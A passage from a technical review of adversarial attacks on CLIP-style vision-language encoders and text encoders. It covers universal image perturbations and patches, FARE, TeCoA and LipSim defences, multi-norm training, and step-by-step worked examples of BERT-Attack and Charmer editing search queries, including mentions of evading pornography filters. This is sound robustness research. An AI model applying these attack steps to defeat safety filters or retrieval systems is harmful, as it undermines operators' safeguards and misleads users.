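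Huang and colleagues avoid most of this cost by using only a few surrogates at a time. From sets of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, the attack picks 4, 8 and 16 per step. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \bar{L}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{T_i}}.$$

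Here $\bar{L}_i$ is a moving average of the encoder's recent losses, $T_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked that encoder, and $T$ is the total number of picks. The loss is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and the altered image, so a high $\bar{L}_i$ means that the perturbation does not yet fool that encoder. The second term is large for encoders that the attack has rarely picked.

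Suppose the attack has made 100 picks. One encoder has an average similarity of 0.8 and 25 picks, so it scores 0.8 + 0.61 = 1.41. Another has an average similarity of 0.3 and 4 picks, so it scores 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82. The attack picks the second encoder next, even though the perturbation already fools it fairly well, because four picks are too few to judge by. After several thousand picks, the second term has shrunk and the attack mostly works on the encoders that are hardest to fool.

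At each step, the attack adds the current perturbation to a batch of 1,024 ImageNet photographs, averages the loss over the chosen encoders and updates the perturbation. It runs for one pass through ImageNet, about 1,250 steps. With the set of 16 encoders, the run took 0.3 GPU-days using one encoder per step and 8.0 using all 16, with similar success.

The number of surrogates matters much more than the rule for choosing them. On encoders outside the set, an L-infinity perturbation made with one surrogate removed 48.4% of clean accuracy. Drawing on 16 surrogates raised this to 66.9% with random picks and 69.2% with the bandit rule.

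On some datasets, the perturbation pushes unrelated images towards the same wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues added one to CIFAR-100 images, one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders classified 99.2% of them as "ray", the fish. On ImageNet, the same encoder's most common answer accounted for only 18.0% of images.

### Results on FARE and TeCoA

Huang and colleagues used surrogate models without adversarial training to make three kinds of universal perturbation: L-infinity noise with a budget of 12/255, penalised L2 noise with no fixed limit on its norm, and a patch that replaces part of the image. They tested all three on FARE and TeCoA encoders adversarially trained at 2/255.

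The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each perturbation destroyed, averaged over eight classification datasets. The first column of figures gives the average for nine ordinary CLIP encoders attacked with perturbations from the set of 64 surrogates.

| Perturbation | Ordinary CLIP encoders | FARE² | TeCoA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| L2, penalised | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
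| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Huang and colleagues do not say which surrogate set they used to make the perturbations for attacking the hardened encoders. It was almost certainly the largest, at least for the patch, because patches from the two smaller sets reached only 49.9% and 55.9% even on ordinary encoders.

L-infinity training made L2 noise attacks about a third less successful on FARE, and 70% less successful on TeCoA, than on ordinary encoders. It helped far more against L-infinity noise, lowering success by 82% and 91% respectively, even though the test budget was six times the training budget. It made no difference against the patch.

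The damage from L2 noise also varied widely between datasets. FARE lost 93.1% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 76.1% on CIFAR-10, both of which consist of tiny images enlarged to the encoder's input size. It lost 47.4% on ImageNet and 23.2% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes and sharper pictures. TeCoA lost less on every dataset, including 46.0% on CIFAR-100 and 13.9% on ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoders fail against L2 noise because they trained only on L-infinity perturbations. Another possible reason is that the L2 noise was larger. The largest perturbation in training at 2/255 has an L2 norm of about 3.0, and the L-infinity noise in the test has a norm of at most 18.3, but the penalty weights allow L2 noise with a norm of 40 or more. If the actual norm was near 18, the L2 noise did more damage with the same total change, and training only on L-infinity perturbations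 is a good explanation. If it was near 50, the L2 noise may have done more damage just because it was larger.

The paper gives the penalty weights but not the resulting norms. Huang and colleagues have released a collection of their perturbations as X-TransferBench, so anyone could measure the norms and settle the point.

### How large is the patch?

An adversarial patch is an area of the image that the attacker can repaint at will. Unlike noise, it makes no attempt to be invisible. A sticker on a road sign is a physical example. Huang and colleagues build the altered image from a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$:

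$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x.$$

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 1 the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0 the photograph is unchanged. The attack learns both the mask and the pattern, so it also chooses where the patch goes and what shape it has. Its objective is

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{adv}}(x')\big]+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\big(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\big).$$

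Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the area of the patch in pixels. $TV$ is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The $TV$ term favours smooth shapes.

Even a small patch lies far outside the range of perturbations used to train FARE and TeCoA. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers half a percent of a 224-pixel image. If it changes each value by half the pixel range, its L2 norm is about 14 and its L-infinity norm is over 60 times the training budget of 2/255, so there was little reason to expect L-infinity training to help.

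But the 96% result may not describe a small patch, because the objective penalizes large patches only weakly. A mask over the whole image covers 50,176 pixels. With the three weights that Huang and colleagues used, this adds a penalty of 1.5 for the set of 16 surrogates, 1.0 for the set of 32 and 0.5 for the set of 64. The loss is a cosine similarity, which starts at 1. With the smallest weight, covering the whole image therefore gives a lower total than leaving it unchanged if that brings the average similarity below 0.5. The smoothness term does not prevent this, because a uniform mask has no variation.

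The jump from 55.9% to 96.0% on ordinary encoders came when the attack doubled its number of surrogates and halved the weight on area. Success rates on individual datasets also match what hiding the whole image would produce. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. An encoder with 90% clean accuracy would lose 88.9% of that accuracy if it fell to 10%. The patch removed 88.8% of clean accuracy for FARE and 88.5% for TeCoA. On ImageNet, where guessing gets 0.1% right, it removed 99.9% for both.

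A small patch that completely dominates the encoder's output could produce the same figures, so the patch was not necessarily large. Huang and colleagues do not report its area. The result shows that L-infinity training gave no protection against this patch. Whether any encoder could have resisted it is unclear without the area, because no defence can classify a photograph that the attacker has covered.

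### Similarity judgements with a fixed L2 budget

In Croce and colleagues' similarity test, the encoder picks whichever of two alternatives has the higher cosine similarity to a reference image, and counts as correct if people made the same choice. The attacker has full access to the encoder but alters only the reference image, within a fixed budget of 4/255 in L-infinity or 3 in L2.

Altering the reference is effective because it changes both similarities at once, and the attacker only has to reverse their order. A successful attack can push accuracy close to zero, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

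The two datasets differ in difficulty. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that vary in features such as pose, perspective and the number of objects. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of real photographs with distortions such as blur or noise, which Croce and colleagues enlarged to 224 by 224 before attacking them. All the FARE and TeCoA encoders in the table were trained against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. ViT-L, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers, which divide the image into small squares, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

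| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | L-infinity | L2 | BAPPS, clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, FARE | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 | 73.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| ViT-B/16, FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| ViT-B/16, TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 20.3 | 16.5 |
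| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |

The L2 attack did more damage in 15 of the 16 comparisons, even though its budget allows only about half as much total change. Its advantage must therefore come from being able to concentrate the change. These comparisons are better evidence of a gap in L-infinity training than the X-Transfer result, where the sizes are unknown.

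The gap varies widely across encoders. For FARE on NIGHTS, it ranges from 1.2 points with ViT-B/32 to 13.2 points with ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 divides the image into the largest squares and ViT-L/14 into the smallest, and larger squares may make a concentrated change harder to exploit. But ViT-L/14 is also a bigger network trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

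The attacks appear to have been strong enough to test robustness reliably. Croce and colleagues reran them against FARE with the ConvNeXt encoder for up to 1,000 steps instead of 100. Accuracy stayed at 74.3% under L-infinity and fell from 66.1% to 65.6% under L2. They also ran Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients, with 5,000 queries per image. It caused no further errors under either norm, so misleading gradients are unlikely to have inflated the scores.

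Adversarial training also improved the clean judgements, which is unusual. The ordinary ViT-L/14 encoder agreed with people on 81.7% of the NIGHTS examples, compared with 87.2% for FARE and 89.1% for TeCoA. Croce and colleagues hypothesise that the training suppresses details that are meaningless to people and leaves features closer to those people use. On zero-shot classification, however, the same fine-tuning lowered the ConvNeXt encoder's clean accuracy by 11 to 15 points, averaged over 13 datasets.

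### LipSim, a metric built for L2 guarantees

LipSim, which Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the opposite approach. It limits how far any L2 perturbation can move the embedding, without training on attacks. The network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves farther than its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

This makes it possible to prove that some judgements are safe. In the simplest version, a metric compares plain distances between embeddings. Suppose the reference is 2.0 away from one alternative and 2.8 away from the other. A perturbation with norm $r$ can increase the first distance by at most $r$ and reduce the second by at most $r$. The order cannot change while $2r$ is less than 0.8, so no attack with a norm below 0.4 can succeed.

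LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim, a metric that matches human judgement on 96.2% of clean NIGHTS examples but on less than 1% under either the L2 or the L-infinity attack. Of two LipSim versions trained further on NIGHTS, the more robust one matched human judgement on 85.1% of clean examples, 53.1% under the L2 attack and 32.8% under the L-infinity attack.

Unlike most of the FARE and TeCoA encoders, LipSim does better under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack. This fits its design, because an L2 guarantee would have to extend to a norm of 6.1, twice the L2 attack's budget, to cover every L-infinity perturbation of 4/255.

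On NIGHTS, TeCoA is clearly more robust than LipSim even under L2 attacks, which LipSim was built to resist. TeCoA scores 72.1% with ViT-L/14, while FARE with the same encoder scores 52.2%, slightly below LipSim. Croce and colleagues' own BAPPS figures contradict their claim that all their robust encoders outperform LipSim by large margins in both clean and robust accuracy. Under the L2 attack on BAPPS, the better LipSim version scores 15.1%, compared with 6.0% for FARE with ConvNeXt and 4.9% for FARE with ViT-L/14. TeCoA with ConvNeXt is only slightly ahead of LipSim, at 15.8%.

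For FARE and TeCoA, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack could lower it. LipSim also has a proven lower limit, so a user who needs that proof might accept a lower score under today's attacks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when the results are on the same scale. Huang and colleagues report the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. On NIGHTS, the L2 attack lowered FARE's accuracy from 87.2% to 52.2%, a relative loss of 40%. The table converts the other ViT-L/14 results the same way.

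| Test | FARE, L-infinity | FARE, L2 | TeCoA, L-infinity | TeCoA, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, NIGHTS | 25% | 40% | 16% | 19% |
| Croce and colleagues, BAPPS | 81% | 93% | 71% | 84% |
| Huang and colleagues, eight datasets | 13% | 58% | 7% | 27% |

In all three tests, L2 perturbations do more damage, and TeCoA resists them better than FARE. Huang and colleagues' L2 figures fall between Croce and colleagues' results on BAPPS, where the encoders look fragile, and on NIGHTS, where they look robust.

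The damage therefore depends heavily on the task. With the same encoder, attack and budget, the damage to FARE rises from 40% on NIGHTS to 93% on BAPPS. This is probably because the two alternatives in BAPPS are often almost equally similar to the reference, so a small shift reverses their order. The lower clean accuracy on BAPPS, about 74%, supports this explanation. Zero-shot classification has a similar problem when many classes resemble each other, as in CIFAR-100.

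The training loss also has a consistent effect. Under L2 attacks, switching from FARE to TeCoA cuts the damage from 58% to 27% in one study and from 40% to 19% in the other. The reason is less clear. FARE keeps the new embedding close to CLIP's original, so it may preserve some of the fragile features that made the original easy to attack, whereas TeCoA can discard features that do not help distinguish the ImageNet classes.

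One experiment supports this explanation. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on unaltered images from NIGHTS using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Under the L2 attack, FARE with ConvNeXt rose from 66.1% to 81.6%, and TeCoA from 78.5% to 84.5%. The gap between them shrank from 12 points to 3, though neither encoder had been trained on L2 attacks. Croce and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning made the encoders rely on a few robust features that suit the task.

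TeCoA resists L2 perturbations better than FARE, but it did worse in a test where a detector compared each image with labelled examples to find pornography. With the ViT-B/16 encoder and no attack, the detector recognised 94.8% of unsafe images using FARE and only 32.2% using TeCoA. Under an L-infinity attack at 8/255, the figures were 74.4% and 36.8%.

FARE did worse in the X-Transfer test than on NIGHTS, even though the X-Transfer attacker knew less. Huang and colleagues' attacker used a single perturbation for all images and had never accessed the victim model, whereas Croce and colleagues' attacker knew the weights and prepared a new perturbation for every image. If the perturbations were the same size and the tasks equally hard, Croce and colleagues' attack should do more damage. But Huang and colleagues' perturbations were probably much larger, and the task in their test was also harder.

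Finally, the two studies used different training budgets, 2/255 and 4/255. Doubling the budget should help, since Schlarmann and colleagues found that it improved FARE's zero-shot accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 4/255. Neither study tested L2 attacks on encoders with both training budgets, so the effect on L2 robustness is unknown. Croce and colleagues also did not test L2 attacks on zero-shot classification. Running an L2 attack with full access to the weights on FARE² and FARE⁴, at several fixed budgets, would separate the effect of the training budget from that of the attack's size.

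### Training against several norms at once

If L-infinity training leaves a gap, an obvious remedy is to train on other perturbations too. Researchers have tried several ways to combine perturbation types when training image classifiers. Most include the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. An L1 budget favours large changes to a few values, even more than an L2 budget does.

Let $P$ be the set of norms, and let $\ell_p$ be the loss after the best attack within the budget for norm $p$. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two objectives:

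$$\text{maximum:}\ \min_\theta\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p\in P}\ell_p\Big],\qquad \text{average:}\ \min_\theta\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\ell_p\Big].$$

Suppose the attacks on a training image reach a loss of 0.9 under L-infinity, 1.2 under L2 and 2.4 under L1. The maximum objective updates the weights using only the L1 version of the image, while the average objective uses all three, for an average loss of 1.5. The maximum matches the worst case, since an attacker who can choose any of the norms will pick the most damaging one. But if L1 attacks are nearly always the strongest, the model rarely trains on the others. The average avoids this but may leave the model vulnerable to the most damaging attack.

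Both objectives need a separate attack for each norm, so with three norms the attacks take three times as much compute. Alternating training picks one norm for each batch, at random or in turn, and takes about as much compute as training against a single norm. Its updates are noisier because consecutive batches may move the weights in different directions.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein reduced the cost further in 2022. They start from a classifier that is already robust to one norm and fine-tune it for a few epochs, alternating between L1 and L-infinity attacks. They leave out L2 because robustness to the two extremes gives some L2 robustness as well. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose its score is $w\cdot x$ and its margin, the change needed to reverse the decision, is $M$. An L-infinity perturbation of size $\epsilon_\infty$ can change the score by at most $\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$,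 and an L1 perturbation of size $\epsilon_1$ by at most $\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$. If the classifier withstands both, neither product exceeds $M$, and so

$$\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty\le\frac{M^2}{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}.$$

An L2 perturbation of size $r$ changes the score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so the classifier also withstands every L2 perturbation smaller than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 75, this bound is about 1.08, whereas L-infinity robustness alone guarantees only 0.016. The argument is exact for linear classifiers but only suggestive for deep networks, because their decision boundaries curve.

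Tramèr and Boneh found that their classifiers trained against several norms were less robust to each kind of attack than classifiers trained on that kind alone. If an attacker can choose the norm, robustness is the share of images on which the model withstands every attack, which cannot be calculated from the separate averages. A model that withstands L-infinity attacks on 60% of images and L2 attacks on 55% may withstand both on as few as 15%, if the failures fall on different images.

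Adding a second norm to adversarial training does not necessarily help against other kinds of attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes, then tested them with attacks not used in training. L-infinity training generalised poorly, and L2 training did better. Joint training on both norms added little, and L2 training alone was hard to beat with other forms of adversarial training.

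### Several norms and larger training runs for vision-language models

FARE's loss does not depend on the L-infinity norm. Its inner maximization could alternate between L1 and L-infinity perturbations, with the same frozen encoder as the target, and its short fine-tuning would suit the approach of Croce and Hein. But Huang and colleagues wrote in X-Transfer (2025) that training against several kinds of perturbation was unexplored for CLIP. It is unclear whether anyone has done it since. The best-known defences of 2025 and 2026, including AoS and ΔCLIP, still train against L-infinity alone.

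Adversarial training at a much larger scale may also help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* presents AdvXL, a method that trains image classifiers on web data against L-infinity perturbations. One of these classifiers beat the earlier ImageNet records for robust accuracy by 11.4 points under L-infinity, 14.2 under L2 and 12.9 under L1, so the improvement extended beyond the training norm. However, these margins do not show how much robustness the model loses when the norm changes. ImageNet classification is also an easier test of transfer than unfamiliar tasks, since FARE and TeCoA do comparatively well on it too.

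There is less evidence for generative VLMs. Malik and colleagues placed AdvXL encoders in LLaVA, and *Double Visual Defense* built its own LLaVA around ΔCLIP. Both reported large gains in caption quality under L-infinity attacks. The AdvXL records make it plausible that these models also resist L2 perturbations better than LLaVA with FARE does, but the caption scores do not measure this.

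## Attacks that change the text

An attacker can leave the image unchanged and alter the text instead, such as a caption, a search query or a prompt for an image generator. PGD does not carry over directly, because it adds up many tiny steps and text can't be changed in tiny steps. A pixel value can go from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but changing the "o" in "dog" means replacing it with a different character, which produces a visible typo or another word, such as "dig".

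Small edits can also change what a text means. Adding two letters turns "a man" into "a woman", whereas adding one level to a pixel value never turns a picture of a man into a picture of a woman. A text encoder therefore has to ignore some small edits and respond to others. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests for both by keeping the image fixed and comparing paraphrases of its caption with versions that change the object, the colour or the count. An attack on the text reveals a fault only if the edit preserves the meaning, which the usual text budgets do not guarantee.

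### Budgets for characters and words

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{lev}}$ counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters needed to turn one string into another. "Dog" is one edit away from "dig", "dogs" and "do", and two away from "dgo". With a budget of $k$ edits, an attacker may replace the caption $S$ with any string in

$$\mathcal{S}_k(S)=\{S' : d_{\text{lev}}(S,S')\le k\}.$$

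The caption "a dog runs along the beach" has 26 characters. If the attacker may use only lower-case letters and spaces, 1,405 other strings lie within one edit of it and about a million within two. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that this number grows exponentially with the number of edits allowed, $k$, so trying every string soon becomes impossible.

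A person can type the altered text if the permitted characters are all on the keyboard. Readers usually recognise a typo and still understand the meaning, but a single edit can change it, for example by turning "bear" into "beer".

The threat model depends on more than $k$, because many papers add further rules. Some forbid changes to the first or last letter of a word, to words of fewer than four letters, or to anything except lower-case English letters. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested a defence from 2020 that gives similarly spelled words the same encoding. Their attack succeeded on 0.96% of film reviews under the full set of rules, and on 98.09% when they dropped only the rule about lower-case letters.

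A word budget limits how many words $w_i$ the attacker may replace, and adds a rule about similarity:

$$\big|\{i : w'_i\ne w_i\}\big|\le m,\qquad s(S,S')\ge\tau.$$

The score $s$ usually comes from a separate network that embeds both sentences and takes their cosine similarity, though some attacks compare individual words instead. The limit $m$ ranges from a single token to a quarter of the words. Anyone can type the altered sentence, and it passes a spelling checker. The attack relies on the similarity score to preserve the meaning, but the score is often a poor guide. "Dog" and "cat" appear in similar sentences, so a network may well rate them as close.

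Robustness to one of these budgets is weak evidence of robustness to the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary training, editing one character changed the answer on 64.0% of reviews, and a word-level attack succeeded on 95.2%. Training on character edits lowered the character-level figure to 20.3% and left the word-level figure unchanged. Training on word replacements lowered the word-level figure to 71.4%, while the character-level figure was 67.3%. The authors conclude that word-level training harms character robustness, but the three-point rise is smaller than the variation between their training runs.

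### Budgets for embeddings and added text

Before a text encoder processes a caption, it looks up a vector for each token. Some researchers let the attacker shift these vectors, typically by up to a fixed L2 distance per token:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le r\quad\text{for every token } i.$$

Others shift the embedding of the whole text. In both cases PGD works just as it does on an image. A shifted vector generally corresponds to no token, so nobody can type the result, and an attacker would need access to the inside of the model. There is also no sentence whose meaning a reader could check.

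This budget is mainly useful for training, since it avoids a slow search through real text, but the protection it gives against changes to real text can be weak. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) attacked six hardened versions of BERT, four of them trained on shifted embeddings, by replacing words in film reviews. The attack succeeded on at least 89% of reviews against every hardened version, compared with 93.5% against ordinary BERT.

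The last common budget lets the attacker add text $A$ to the original and limits only its length:

$$S'=S\oplus A,\qquad |A|\le m\ \text{tokens}.$$

*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses short suffixes of this kind against image generators that rely on CLIP's text encoder. CLIP has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so roughly $3\times10^{23}$ five-token suffixes are possible. A search that changed several tokens at each step succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attacks.

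A person can usually type such a suffix, though it may look like nonsense. The suffix leaves the original words unchanged, but a limit on its length doesn't restrict its meaning. If the attacker adds "chased by two cats" to the caption about the dog, a generator that draws cats is correct. With models that answer in words, the suffix can also be an instruction.

### BERT-Attack and Charmer on one caption

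Suppose a user searches a photo library for "a dog runs along the beach". CLIP gives the right photograph a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the query and the highest-scoring wrong one 0.26. The attacker wants a wrong photograph to come first. Two widely used attacks can do this using only the model's scores, not its weights. The similarities and word choices in this example are invented to show the steps.

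BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, designed for text classifiers, works on whole words. It first blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the score of the correct answer $y$ falls:

$$I_{w_i}=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\backslash w_i}).$$

Here $o_y(S)$ is the score with the full text and $o_y(S_{\backslash w_i})$ is the score without word $i$. In the search example, the score is the similarity to the right photograph. Blanking "dog" lowers it the most, from 0.30 to 0.22, so the attack starts with that word. Blanking "beach" lowers it to 0.25, and blanking any other word barely changes it.

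It then gives the complete caption to BERT, which predicts the most likely words at each position. Li and colleagues leave the chosen word visible because, if they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well predict "dog". For the caption, BERT might predict "puppy", "horse" and "cat".

The attack tries each proposed word. "Puppy" leaves the similarity at 0.29, "horse" lowers it to 0.24 and "cat" to 0.23. If any of these words makes a wrong photograph rank first, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps "cat", which lowers the similarity most, and moves on to "beach".

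The new query, "a cat runs along the beach", no longer describes the photograph. A model that now ranks the photograph lower is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or unrelated words. They filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks, but that filter would not remove "cat", which is not an antonym of "dog".

Charmer, the attack in Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues' paper, edits characters. It maximises the margin by which the best wrong answer beats the right one,

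$$L=\max_{\hat y\ne y}f(S')_{\hat y}-f(S')_y,$$

where $f(S')_y$ is the score of answer $y$. For the original query the margin is $0.26-0.30=-0.04$, and the attack succeeds once it reaches zero.

An edit can change any of the caption's 26 characters or fill any of the 27 gaps before, between and after them, which makes 53 positions. Charmer tests each position by putting a space there, or by deleting the character if it is already a space. It can then identify the positions that matter without trying every letter at each one. Replacing the "o" in "dog" with a space gives "a d g runs along the beach", which might raise the margin to $-0.02$, a larger increase than the test produces at any other position.

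Charmer keeps the 20 most promising positions and tries every permitted character in each, as well as deletion. With 27 characters, that makes 560 candidates. Together with the 53 tests, the first edit takes 613 evaluations, fewer than half of the 1,405 needed to try every string within one edit. The reduction is much larger for a long news article, because the number of candidates in this second step doesn't grow with the length of the text.

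Suppose the best candidate is "a dig runs along the beach", with a margin of 0.01. Because the margin is positive, the attack has succeeded with one edit. If the margin were still negative and the budget allowed another edit, Charmer would repeat both steps on the altered caption. Charmer picks edits one at a time and never revisits them, so it can miss two edits that work only in combination.

### How often the meaning changes

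The first human checks of word-level attacks were small, but their results were encouraging. Li and colleagues asked three people to label altered and original texts. The majority label was correct for 85% of altered film reviews and 91% of originals. For sentence pairs, where people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, the figures were 70% and 90%. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) also reported in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that their attack, TextFooler, preserves meaning and grammar.

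Later checks were less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people the original and altered texts and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of films and services, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants identified the correct sentiment for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the remaining 28.1% of altered texts as ones people would classify differently. But people also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17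 of those 28.1 percentage points.

People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is not significantly worse than for the originals. They labelled 71.1% of BERT-Attack's texts correctly, and only 55.4% of the texts from each of two other attacks. They also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

The figure later papers quote most often, that 56.5% of attacks change the meaning, comes from a much smaller test. Hou and colleagues took 100 film reviews on which both TextGrad and a rival attack had fooled the model, and asked four people whether each altered review was positive or negative. On average, their answers matched the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's texts. The remaining 56.5% measures changes in sentiment rather than meaning in general, and Hou and colleagues did not report how often people mislabel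 unaltered reviews.

The result is still damaging because the annotators agreed with the supposedly fooled model more often than with the original label. There are only two possible labels, so a fooled model must have given the opposite of the original one.

TextGrad's reported success rate on these reviews was 93.5%. If only 43.5% of the successes are valid, the attack fools the model on about 41% of reviews without changing their sentiment. This is a rough estimate from 100 examples, but it shows that a success rate can depend heavily on how validity is checked, and most papers leave that check to software.

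Software does not seem to be a good substitute for human judges in checking whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers. Human judges found that only 11% of the entry's adversarial examples preserved the original meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested. One reason was that the software compared texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results, so one ruined sentence hardly affected the score.

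Most of this evidence concerns sentiment, which is easier to preserve than the accuracy of a caption. Replacing "dog" with "cat" usually doesn't change the sentiment of a film review, but it makes a caption wrong. Word-level attacks on image-text models may therefore change the relevant meaning more often than these studies indicate.

Character edits have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, which introduced the LEAF defence for text encoders, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) let Charmer make two unrestricted edits per caption and gave the edited captions to an image generator. Charmer turned "stop sign" into "shop sign" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator correctly drew what the new captions described.

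They therefore adopted a rule that Patibandla Chanakya and colleagues had proposed for image generators in 2024, which forbids edits that create a new English word. Their program counts the dictionary words before and after each edit and accepts the edit only if the number falls. "Dig" fails this test because the caption still has six English words, while "dqg" passes.

The rule depends on the dictionary, and it allowed a change from "grass" to "grads" because the dictionary did not include "grads". It also doesn't test whether a reader could recover the damaged word. "A big burly !rizzly bear" is still clear, but "dqg" in "a dqg runs along the beach" is less clear.

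### Who controls the text

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked the class prompts used in zero-shot image classification, which the defender normally controls. They used BERT-Attack to change one token in each prompt, such as "This is a photo of a dog". Most of the changes were to the class name. The table shows the effect on the accuracy of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32.

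| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, original prompts (%) | One token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.6 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.3 | 37.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 59.5 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.2 | 13.7 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that text attacks get stronger as the number of classes grows. This is plausible, because with 1,000 classes a prompt's embedding needs to move only a little before another class fits the image better. But an attacker who can rewrite the stored prompts could swap "dog" and "cat" without any search. The figures are evidence of how strongly CLIP depends on the class name, but not that someone who uploads a photograph could cause this damage. The threat is more realistic in a service that lets other people supply the class names.

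In retrieval, users write the queries and normally want good results. Their typos are accidental, so testing with the worst possible typo overstates the risk they face. An attacker has a clearer motive when writing the texts that others search. For example, a seller could edit a product description so that it matches unrelated photographs. Joint attacks such as Co-Attack also alter the image.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues give another reason to study queries: companies use CLIP to filter datasets and detect pornography. An altered query could make such a filter miss images. In most filters, however, the operator writes the query, so this attack has the same weakness as the attack on class prompts.

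Users also write the questions for a generative VLM and the prompts for an image generator. A user trying to get around the developer's rules doesn't care whether the text looks natural, so the 60% of texts that people find suspicious could still work. Someone spreading disinformation needs natural text, because it must get past the filter and then convince human readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should specify the system they have in mind and choose criteria that fit it.

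### Damage to undefended text encoders

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of the damage from text-only attacks. In one test, they reverse zero-shot image classification by using one image to represent each of four news topics. CLIP then assigns a news item from the AG-News dataset to the topic whose image embedding is most similar to the item's. The attacker can edit the news item but not the images, so this threat model fits any system that sorts texts written by outsiders.

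The other test uses 1,000 COCO captions as queries to retrieve photographs. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the right photograph comes first. Charmer edited each query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated sentence, and the results are averages over three such sentences. The names in the table describe the image encoders, but each model has its own text encoder. All figures are percentages.

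| Model | AG-News accuracy, clean | 1 edit | COCO Recall@1, clean | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.4 | 44.7 | 49.1 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 71.1 | 37.6 | 58.6 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 67.3 | 35.8 | 60.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 |

On AG-News, editing one character makes ViT-L/14 misclassify about 40% of the items it had classified correctly. The figure is about 47% for the two larger models, so size alone gives no protection here. With four edits, ViT-L/14's accuracy is close to zero.

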